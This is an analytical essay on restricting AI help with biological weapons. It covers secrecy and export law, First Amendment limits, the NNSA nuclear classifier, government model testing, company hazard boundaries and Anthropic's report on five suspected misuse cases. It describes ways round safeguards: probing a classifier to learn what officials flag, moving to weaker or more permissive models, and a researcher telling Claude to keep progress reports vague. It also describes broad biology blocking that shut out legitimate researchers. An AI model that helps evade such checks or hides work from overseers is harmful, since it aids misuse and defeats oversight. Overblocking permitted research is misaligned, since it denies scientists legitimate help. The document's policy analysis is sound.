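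Officials have often wanted something between classification and open publication. After the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Department drafted a regulation to extend information controls to basic and applied research, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* (Knezo 2006) describes wider efforts to protect information that fell short of classification. In the 2011 dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, the government asked, but did not order, the journals to leave out details. The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy instructed research institutions to "avoid public release of information compromising national security". That instruction seems hard to reconcile with the 1985 directive if the information is unclassified and no statute covers it.

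Under the select agent rules, which rest on a 2002 law, the government lists agents and toxins with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". Laboratories must register to possess, use or transfer them, and the FBI screens the staff. For listed viruses, the rules also cover "nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms", so a laboratory may need to register before it holds a strand of genetic material, though it can store the same sequence on a computer without registering. A developer would not possess a listed virus just because its AI model explained how to grow it.

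Under US export controls, the Commerce Department requires a licence to send certain technology abroad, including some of the know-how for producing listed pathogens. Sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export". But the rules exclude published information, meaning anything "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". They also exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A model that repeats a journal article to a user in another country is therefore sharing excluded information. It is less clear how the rules apply if the model derives an unpublished method. A developer can also take unclassified software outside the rules by posting it publicly, which is a problem for controlling open-weight models.

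The Commerce Department has made at least one exception to this exclusion that might suit biology. Since 2020, files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun have remained controlled even after someone posts them online. A genetic sequence ready for a DNA synthesis machine is a similar kind of file. The gun rule doesn't restrict ordinary discussion of firearms, and a biological version could likewise avoid restricting ordinary virology.

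Since 1999, federal law has restricted teaching people to make a weapon of mass destruction and distributing information on how to do it. Either is a crime if the speaker acts "with the intent that the teaching, demonstration, or information be used for" a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular recipient intends such a use. The law applies to private people and to information from any source, including a public library. But an AI company that sells a general assistant does not intend an attack and usually knows little about the user. The statute would matter if employees learned that a particular customer was planning an attack and let the model go on helping.

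**Invention secrecy.** A government agency can have the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on a patent application if disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The order can stop a private inventor who has never worked for the government from disclosing the invention. The House committee found that about 3,500 orders were in force in 1980 and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. These orders cover very little of what concerns an AI developer, because people do not patent chatbot answers and the Patent Office cannot make a published method secret again.

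A developer that lets its model answer the vaccine request from published papers probably breaks none of these rules, because it holds no virus, applies for no patent and does not want to help an attacker. Congress would need to pass a new law to forbid that answer, as it would to ban privately funded DGOF research.

### Would a new law survive the First Amendment?

The First Amendment's protection of speech restrains the government, not private companies, so Anthropic can refuse the vaccine request for any reason. The constitutional question arises when the state makes it refuse, whether by law or by threats. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing other people's speech.

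American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints and of content-based laws, which punish or burden speech because of its subject or message. A content-based law generally has to pass strict scrutiny. *Unsettled Law* (2024) explains that this means the law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn. Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling interest, so the argument would mostly be about narrowness. A law that fined developers whose models discussed vaccine escape would cover a lot of ordinary medicine and might well fail. A law against supplying a working procedure for a particular class of enhanced virus would have a better chance, as long as it restricted only the models' answers.

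Requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model would raise the issue of prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably accept such a requirement because it could include procedural safeguards for developers. They are less hopeful about copying the Atomic Energy Act by classifying private AI research. That would be a "classic prior restraint", which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They favour strict controls on dangerous AI and call research classification sound policy, so their doubts about its legality carry some weight. Their paper is about AI research, but a law that made privately produced biological information secret would face the same test.

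The government's power to restrict training data would depend on who held the data. The government can decline to release a dataset it owns, and it has some freedom to attach conditions to grants. An order forbidding a private laboratory to publish its own results would be an ordinary prior restraint. A ban on training with already public papers is harder to classify. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that creating and disseminating information is speech, but a judge might regard training as a step in manufacturing a product. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms used to build models, but probably not the weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

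*Unsettled Law* raises the possibility that a model's answer isn't speech at all, in which case the government would have "wide latitude" to regulate it. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues instead that AI-generated content qualifies for protection "insofar as it bears on democratic self-government". That argument supports protecting a political essay more than it supports protecting instructions for growing a virus. Mark and Scher attribute the speech right to the person using the model, as they might with any other writing tool, and deny that the model has rights of its own.

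Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was. She did allow the company, Character Technologies, to invoke its users' right to receive speech. This early ruling concerned alleged harm to a child, so it doesn't show how a court would treat a scientist who wanted an answer about immunology.

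Even if an AI system's answers are speech, the state can forbid giving certain kinds of help to certain people. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The law barred help only to those groups, so others could still receive training in the same subjects. By the same logic, Congress might find it easier to make developers check who receives detailed laboratory help than to forbid the help altogether.

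British law gives the government more power to restrict information. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to collect or record information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism". Prosecutors don't have to prove a plan to use it, although the accused can plead a reasonable excuse, which includes academic research. A British user who saved a model's instructions for spreading a pathogen could therefore face prosecution where an American probably would not. But the Export Control Act 2002 stops ministers from regulating communication "in the ordinary course of scientific research" unless the interference is necessary. The terrorism offence also depends on what an individual collects, so it doesn't give developers a list of what a model should refuse.

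### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The government already held most nuclear secrets when Congress passed a law to protect them, which made restriction much easier. The physics was public, because news of fission spread quickly after German scientists discovered it in late 1938. But the bomb was engineered inside a state project, and according to the House committee, scarcely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of it.

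Biological information is in nearly the opposite position. Thousands of universities, hospitals and companies in many countries produce it, journals and public databases distribute it, and doctors need it. Declaring "all data concerning" the transmissibility of viruses secret from the moment they are created would make a large part of the world's medical literature illegal to share. Congress had to loosen even the nuclear law once the information became useful to business. By 1953 companies were pressing for access to reactor technology, and the 1954 Act gave it to those that accepted security rules.

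The two fields also differ in what an attacker needs besides information. Warren observed that a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry. Mark and Scher note that there have been no widely publicised reports of anyone but a state possessing a nuclear weapon, and they suggest that secrecy may have helped indirectly to prevent this. Its contribution is hard to measure because governments also guarded the uranium and plutonium. Biology has no equally scarce ingredient, and a pathogen can multiply. This makes secrecy more attractive to people who worry that materials controls are weak, but it also means that an attacker who learns a secret faces fewer remaining obstacles.

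### A narrower biological version

The most serious proposals don't try to make old knowledge secret. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) recommends restricting access to "a narrow set of pathogen data" that carries particular AI-related risks, with regular review and open access for nearly everything else. In Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons*, co-author Bloomfield describes a government panel that would regulate a small part of the biological data scientists generate in the future. The restrictions would affect an estimated 1% of data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast with another co-author, Jassi Pannu.

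Focusing on future data avoids the worst problem with the nuclear comparison, because a dataset that doesn't exist yet has no copies to recall. The government may also be paying for it. The technical reason for starting there, according to Black, Webster and colleagues (2026), is that the kind of data a biological model learns from is closely tied to what it can do. NIH provides a practical precedent, since it already protects privacy by making scientists apply for access to some human genetic data. Steph Guerra of RAND, a research organisation, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that pharmaceutical companies already keep a lot of their data proprietary, and that she worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities.

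The objections are partly that secrecy may spread and outlast its purpose once a government has the power to impose it. The House committee found that a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles, made for a military aircraft, lasted until 1975, although the Air Force had declassified the tiles in 1970. Invention secrecy began as a wartime measure, and a 1950 emergency proclamation kept the orders in force without review for 27 years. A panel that started with 1% of biological data could easily add to it and seldom remove anything, since its members would take the blame for a disaster but hardly any for a vaccine that arrived late. The *Science* proposal does call for regular reassessment, which would help if somebody had the power to insist on it.

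Fear of breaking the law can also hinder research into the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers who test whether AI helps with weapons development risk accidentally violating national security laws or treaties, so they often use harmless substitute tasks. Broader secrecy rules would probably hinder this research further unless they explicitly protected it.

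An American law also would not control what other countries discover. The senators who created Restricted Data wrote in 1946 that most nuclear secrets were "secrets of nature" which others could find. Secrecy can even help other countries look for them. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

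None of this rules out the narrow proposal, but its supporters would need to settle its legal basis. If the panel only set conditions for access to government databases, it might need little new law. If it restricted unclassified results from federally funded universities, it would conflict with the 1985 directive, and Congress would probably have to act. If it told private laboratories what they could publish, it would face Warren's problem without the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. The first version is the easiest to defend. It would let the government decide what some future models can learn from restricted data, while leaving developers to decide what their models should do with the biology already in print.

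## How can governments share classified weapons knowledge with AI developers?

A company that decides what its model may explain about published biology may not know which parts would help someone build a weapon. Thousands of papers describe how viruses spread, and somebody who has studied old weapons programmes might know that most attempts fail at a step that looks routine in one of those papers. People with this knowledge mostly work for governments and often can't legally share it with a company. The company also has private knowledge of what its model can do without safeguards and what users ask, but it can't tell which of a million answers would have helped an attacker.

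### Ways round the secrecy

The most direct method is to give some employees at AI companies security clearances, which let them see classified material. These employees learn what worries officials, and officials learn how the model works from people who built it. But the cleared employees can't share the classified material with uncleared colleagues, who may include most of the people writing the rules and training the classifiers. Cleared employees would have to ask for a topic to be blocked without explaining why, and the request itself might reveal the secret. In the United States, clearances also generally go only to citizens, while AI companies hire worldwide.

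A company can instead hand its model to government testers, who put secret questions to it and tell the company only whether it passed. Officials learn much more from this than the company does. A company that isn't told why its model failed might respond by blocking most of virology. An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up something close to this for hacking, but not for biology. It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

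Officials can also write down warning signs, called risk indicators, that don't reveal the underlying secret. The company then trains a classifier to recognise them, learning what kinds of conversation to look for but not always why. Officials learn how well the classifier finds those conversations. They have to make the indicators general enough to release but specific enough to be useful.

Testing inside a secure government facility or computer network lets officials use classified information in their questions, because neither the questions nor the answers leave. Someone still has to decide whether to give the company a verdict, a set of indicators or a full account for cleared staff afterwards.

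### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons, have combined secure testing with risk indicators. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

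Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, after a year of testing, NNSA gave the company a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team, who used it to build a classifier.

The two sides then had to test the classifier without revealing NNSA's secrets or exposing Anthropic's users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts supplied by NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated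 the process.

In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These results are good, but the test was small. The three figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so if there were around 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate of 3 or 4%. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 mistaken flags in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Because the prompts were developed from NNSA's own examples, the test was also unlikely to reveal a danger missing from the agency's list.

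When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, the classifier mistakenly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who hadn't known it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers were using deliberately alarming prompts, and somebody who really wanted a weapon would probably be more careful.

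The figures show that the method is workable, but not how much the classified knowledge contributed. A nuclear engineer working from public textbooks might have produced a list that did nearly as well, or one that did much worse, and Anthropic published no comparison with a classifier built that way.

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. It also suggested that such partnerships could address other national security threats, and biology is an obvious candidate.

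### Who would write the list for biology?

NNSA could write its list because its laboratories design nuclear weapons. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and a 1972 international treaty bans such weapons, so a government that complies has no current designers to ask. Its relevant knowledge is spread across several agencies. Defence laboratories study how to protect people against biological attack, intelligence agencies collect evidence of what other states and terrorists have tried, and health and agriculture departments know how outbreaks develop. Many experts in the newest methods work in universities and have never held a security clearance.

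Steph Guerra, who built up the federal government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks before she joined RAND, describes three biological dangers in a RAND podcast (2026). A model could help somebody acquire a biological weapon, get past the controls on materials, or design something that doesn't exist in nature. A veteran of a defence laboratory might know most about the first, investigators and DNA suppliers about the second, and computational biologists about the third. One agency could collect their warnings, but it would have to rely on all of them.

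Dangerous and legitimate questions are also harder to tell apart in biology than in nuclear work. A question about designing a warhead usually looks different from one about running a reactor, but an attacker and a vaccine developer could both ask the same question about vaccine escape. If officials listed vaccine escape as an indicator, they would flag vaccine developers too. Secret knowledge would help only if it concerned something other than the topic, such as a combination of questions that an attacker would need to ask and a vaccine developer wouldn't. Nobody has shown publicly that officials know of such combinations.

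In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, comes closest to doing for biology what NNSA did for nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with it from 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model can do, including things it would normally refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

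So an official with secret biological knowledge has a way to question a model. The announcement gives no examples from biology, so it is less clear whether anyone has done this. The centre has since been renamed, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" on subjects that include biosecurity. It is supposed to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. One or more of these would presumably handle classified biological tests, but the page doesn't assign the tests to any of them.

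Even unclassified testing has to be selective. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that leading companies already run large and costly sets of biological tests. It advises CAISI to start from the most harmful outcomes, identify the model abilities that could lead to them, and design tests for those abilities. Officials with access to intelligence might be especially good at identifying these abilities, because they may know which ones past attackers lacked.

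Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the institute's staff had tried to break the company's biological safeguards and reported the weaknesses they found. Microsoft has also signed a testing agreement with the institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Companies can learn from this testing where their safeguards fail to enforce their own rules, but it won't necessarily reveal whether the rules leave out something that a weapons expert would worry about.

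In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces what appears to be the official text. The government is contributing £100 million, OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. The lab is part of a wider initiative that includes the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has much of the government's expertise on biological defence. Weapons specialists and AI companies will therefore work in the same programme.

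But the lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times describes one of the lab's two objectives as making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The official text mentions preventing biological threats, but it doesn't assign the lab to test commercial models or advise on what they should withhold. That work seems likely to stay with UK AISI, which received extra funding in the same announcement. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the sum as 120 million euros, though the currency should apparently be pounds.

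### Can a classifier keep a secret?

A classifier trained on secret information might leak it. An attacker could send it thousands of slightly different questions, note which ones it blocked, and work out what officials consider important. If it reacted strongly to one obscure laboratory step, the attacker would know where to look. The government might therefore decide that the classifier was itself classified, and a company could hardly run a classified program on every customer's conversation.

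NNSA limited what the classifier could reveal by choosing, before training began, indicators that it was willing to share. It also helps that Anthropic first used the classifier to monitor conversations, because a user who gets a normal answer can't easily tell that the question was flagged. A user whose biology question goes to a weaker model can usually see that something has happened. Silent monitoring reveals less but lets the answer through, so it is better suited to dangers that develop over many conversations than to a single answer that could do the damage on its own.

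Officials could also hide the important items among many unimportant ones. Probing would then reveal less, but more people with ordinary questions would be refused. Each detail that officials remove from the list for safety also makes the classifier less accurate, and a company might learn little from a heavily edited list beyond what its own biologists had already guessed.

Testing creates other places from which secrets can leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A central store of biological test questions, with the best answers from models without safeguards, would be at least as attractive. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommends that officials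 develop security for their biological tests alongside the tests.

A more technical remedy would let each side keep its secrets during a test. In March 2026, NIST announced that CAISI would work with OpenMined, whose software lets people analyse data without taking possession of it, on evaluations that protect both the model's developer and the data's owner. In principle, officials could test a company's model with secret questions that the company couldn't read, and the officials wouldn't get a copy of the model. The announcement is about testing in general and gives workplace productivity as an example. Even if the method worked perfectly for biology, it would only produce a score, and the company would still need someone to tell it what to block.

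### Who gets the help, and who depends on whom

Five American companies had agreements with CAISI by May 2026. Smaller developers and those in other countries have to guess which knowledge is dangerous, while a company with an agreement may be able to claim that government experts helped it decide. Officials have a decent reason to keep the group small, since every additional recipient increases the chance of a leak, but an attacker can choose a model from a developer that received no help.

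Sharing across borders is harder still. The CAISI page lists US "dominance" of international standards among the centre's aims, so a foreign company might wonder whether a list from the centre was meant to protect the public or American business. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but giving a rival indicators is very different from assessing its model. Indicators in the form of a classifier would also give an open-weight model little protection, because people who download the model can run it without the classifier. The developer would have to use the indicators earlier, to filter the training data.

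The testers also depend on the companies they test. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre has no permanent legal standing. A company that disliked its results could stop cooperating. In Britain, two AI companies are supplying up to two-thirds of the support announced for the Biosecurity Lab, as their own products and services. This matters little while the lab works on vaccines, but if ministers later asked it to help decide what models should withhold, it would be judging the companies whose models it needed for its research. The government says the lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, which might help, depending on who sits on the committee.

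Staffing raises a similar problem. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. He had given up shares in the company to take the post. Such concern is reasonable in general, but most people who understand how AI models behave have worked for the companies that make them, so a strict rule against these ties would leave few candidates.

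Companies also have reasons to be nervous, because the government that tests them may be their customer and sometimes their opponent. In February 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described Anthropic's models as the first from a frontier company on the government's classified networks and in its national laboratories. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic renegotiated its deal with CAISI while fighting the government in court. The administration also required the company to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company in that position might hesitate to show officials everything its model can do, and officials could withhold weapons knowledge from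 a company they wanted to punish.

People outside these arrangements have very little information about them. The accuracy figures for the nuclear classifier come from Anthropic, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. If a biology classifier used official indicators, the vaccine group couldn't tell whether it had been refused because of a secret warning, a company rule or a mistake. Companies might find this convenient, since they could attribute an unpopular refusal to national security and nobody outside could contradict them.

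Some politicians want to replace the voluntary arrangements. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a law requiring the Energy Department to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, and Hawley told reporters he wants reporting and monitoring to be mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The department has laboratories equipped for secret work and experience with Anthropic's classifier, but it would have to get much of the biology from other agencies. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, also argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. For a secret test, that would mean deciding in advance what happens when a model fails. Compulsory testing would guarantee officials access to the models, but developers would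 still depend on those officials to describe the danger in terms a classifier could use.

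## How do AI companies draw the line, and whom does it stop?

Until officials provide such a description, AI companies write their own. Hardly anyone disputes the aim of stopping AI models from helping with a biological weapon, but each company has to turn that aim into rules that a program can apply to a stranger's question.

### From a usage policy to a classifier

The broadest rule is the usage policy, which the company writes and customers accept when they sign up. Anthropic's policy prohibits designing and developing weapons. This covers people who ask outright for a weapon, but it doesn't help much with the vaccine request, because the vaccine group isn't designing a weapon and an attacker could easily avoid mentioning one.

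The classifier's constitution has to settle such cases, and outsiders know much less about it. Anthropic spent several weeks in the summer of 2026 rewriting the one for Fable 5. In its account of the rewrite, Anthropic mentions a "diverse range of experts" without naming them. It also describes the rules without reproducing them, so a virologist who suspects that a rule is mistaken cannot examine its wording.

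The company then needs labelled examples to train the classifier. In a method that Anthropic published in early 2025, a language model writes most of the examples by following the constitution. Each example is labelled according to the rule it was written to illustrate, and a biologist doesn't have to read the example. This makes retraining quick, but one badly worded rule can produce thousands of mislabelled examples. It is unclear how much of Fable 5's training data came from this method.

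Anthropic has also widened what it is trying to prevent. According to its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known bioweapons. Tests had shown that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic is no longer confident of this for its newest models, so Fable 5's safeguards cover a wide range of dual-use research. Anthropic therefore applies at least two hazard boundaries, a narrow one for some models and a much wider one for Fable.

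For ordinary Fable users, the wider boundary rules out virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged in August that this made the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It blocked nearly all biology at launch so that everyone else could start using the model, rather than holding Fable back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Biologists therefore bore most of the burden of the early release.

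Anthropic's own researchers did not have to wait for access. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, also from August, describes work that used a combination of Mythos and Opus models while life science research tasks were "currently blocked in our most capable model". Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an early step in making some drugs. Anthropic said it did not offer the same abilities to everyone because of the risk of bioweapons.

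When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it checked answers in two stages. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determined which category of threat an answer belonged to and whether the user should see it. The second stage can use more computation per conversation because it handles far fewer of them. Someone at OpenAI has to write the categories, and an answer about vaccine escape could fit more than one.

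Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that in July Google DeepMind announced a "bioresilience" programme to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The programme may help defend people against an attack, but a vaccine developer can't learn from it which questions Google's Gemini models will refuse.

Companies with similar policies can draw very different boundaries. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit help with bioweapons, but their models were far apart in Marshall and colleagues' tests, and a user can't learn this from the companies' usage policies.

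### Getting permission, or getting a decision reversed

Anthropic released the model before the trusted access that was supposed to open it to biologists. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced two versions in June 2026, and the less restricted one went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Biologists were still waiting in August. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a vendor's guide, describes the Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only in early September. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply.

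Those who get access have to accept more monitoring. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to check for misuse, which may be awkward for a drug company with unpublished results. It plans an alternative that keeps the records on the customer's own systems and runs automated checks there.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and what it wants to use the model for. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the model still blocks anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks. Institutions apply through their account representative, so a university laboratory without a contract has no representative to contact.

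Both companies judge institutions more than individual questions. This makes sense because an institution has a biosafety committee, an address and a reputation to lose, but it disadvantages competent scientists at small companies or poor universities. The definition of an eligible scientist can also be narrow. For a separate benefit, a subscription plan for scientists, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* limits registration to principal investigators, or their equivalents, at academic or non-profit institutions, who can then add members of their laboratories. If a company used that definition for trusted access, it would exclude most people who develop vaccines commercially.

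A user who gets a mistaken refusal has fewer options. They can rephrase the question, accept an answer from a weaker model or send feedback. Feedback may improve the next classifier, but the vaccine group still won't get a reasoned decision on its request. People whose accounts Anthropic or OpenAI has closed can ask for a review, which the same company carries out.

### Ten attackers in ten million requests

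Companies make so many mistaken refusals partly because attackers are rare. Suppose that a company receives 10 million biology requests, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. These inputs are invented, but the consequences follow by simple arithmetic:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10;
- false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.005, or about 50,000.

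Only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. At five minutes each, a person would need more than 4,000 hours to review them all, or roughly two years of full-time work. Most of the 10 real cases would probably look like legitimate research, so the reviewer might dismiss some of them.

Making the classifier catch more attackers hardly changes this. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal more:

| Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
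|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.9 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,050 |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 9.99 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,010 |
| 99% | 0.075% | 9.9 | 7,500 | 1 in 760 |

In the last row, false alarms are 85% lower, the same proportion by which Anthropic's August update reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks. The row is only an illustration. Anthropic published the reduction but not the number of fallbacks before or after it, so people outside the company can't use the reduction to work out how often Fable 5 is wrong.

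Some absolute figures exist for other systems. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an experimental classifier increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary Claude traffic, which is close to the 0.5% in the invented example. But that traffic covered every subject, and the rate among biology questions could be much higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not answer 23.7% of Marshall and colleagues' benign and near-boundary prompts, but that figure probably overstates how often an ordinary user's questions would go unanswered. The test of the nuclear classifier was too small to rule out a rate near 0.5%.

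Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean content that the classifier flags even though the company's rules place it outside the boundary. Dual-use virology is inside the boundary, so blocking the vaccine request counts as a correct decision even though the group means no harm. Under this definition, a company could report zero false positives while refusing such requests from every vaccine developer.

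The 99% catch rate is optimistic too, because an attacker can try again. If each of ten differently worded attempts had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be almost 10%. A company can respond by looking for accounts that trigger many alarms, which is probably the best use of a noisy classifier. But a virologist's account will also trigger many, and then somebody has to make a judgement about the person.

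### Five groups of scientists

Anthropic described five such judgements in September 2026. It believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. All five cases came from countries where the company doesn't offer its service.

The chikungunya case began in May, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, and it has no licensed treatment. The applicants wanted to alter its ability to spread and evade immunity, and to select for more harmful versions in live animals. Anthropic accepted that similar research could lead to better vaccines. It was concerned by the combination of the experiments and their location, because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.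 It also pointed out that chikungunya circulates naturally, so people might mistake a deliberate release for an ordinary outbreak.

The classifier had apparently blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated anyway. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian and military institutions. It closed the associated accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities.

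In the second case, a researcher from a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimated that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have.

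The other three cases mostly got past the classifier. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. The project aimed to understand how these viruses disable immunity and focused on weakening the viruses, so the classifier allowed it. In another, a researcher compiled an atlas of venom peptides and built a system for optimising them. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis. In the third, a researcher was redesigning toxins for a national programme, largely in a therapeutic context, and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

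Anthropic says its classifier let the venom and toxin work through "by design", because it exists to stop novices from obtaining known, potentially catastrophic weapons. These researchers were experts working on new molecules. The company closed both of their accounts for breaking its rule on supported regions. That rule was much easier to apply than a rule about biology, since Anthropic only had to establish where the users were. But a scientist in Boston could have run the same toxin project without breaking the regional rule.

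Anthropic said of all five groups, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic said of the chikungunya work, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning.

In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, gave reasons to doubt that. The pathogens currently threaten public health in various parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases that might affect its troops. To judge whether the work belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications and funding, and any other evidence of such a programme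 in that country. He thought the users might have tried to get round Anthropic's restrictions out of secrecy, or simply because they were scientists who wanted the best tools. An unnamed expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with the second explanation.

Anthropic partly answers this by citing the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If researchers may not know what their work is for, an innocent explanation from them proves little. This is a fair point, but it would apply equally to a researcher at any government laboratory, and no user could refute it.

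Closing the accounts seems reasonable to me only as enforcement of a rule about who may use the service.

Anthropic doesn't claim to have the evidence needed to treat the judgement as a finding about the scientists. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. This protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the judgement.

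The bans did not stop the research. The platform's operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya work continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its results. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that classifiers can't reliably identify intent in technical dual-use work, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

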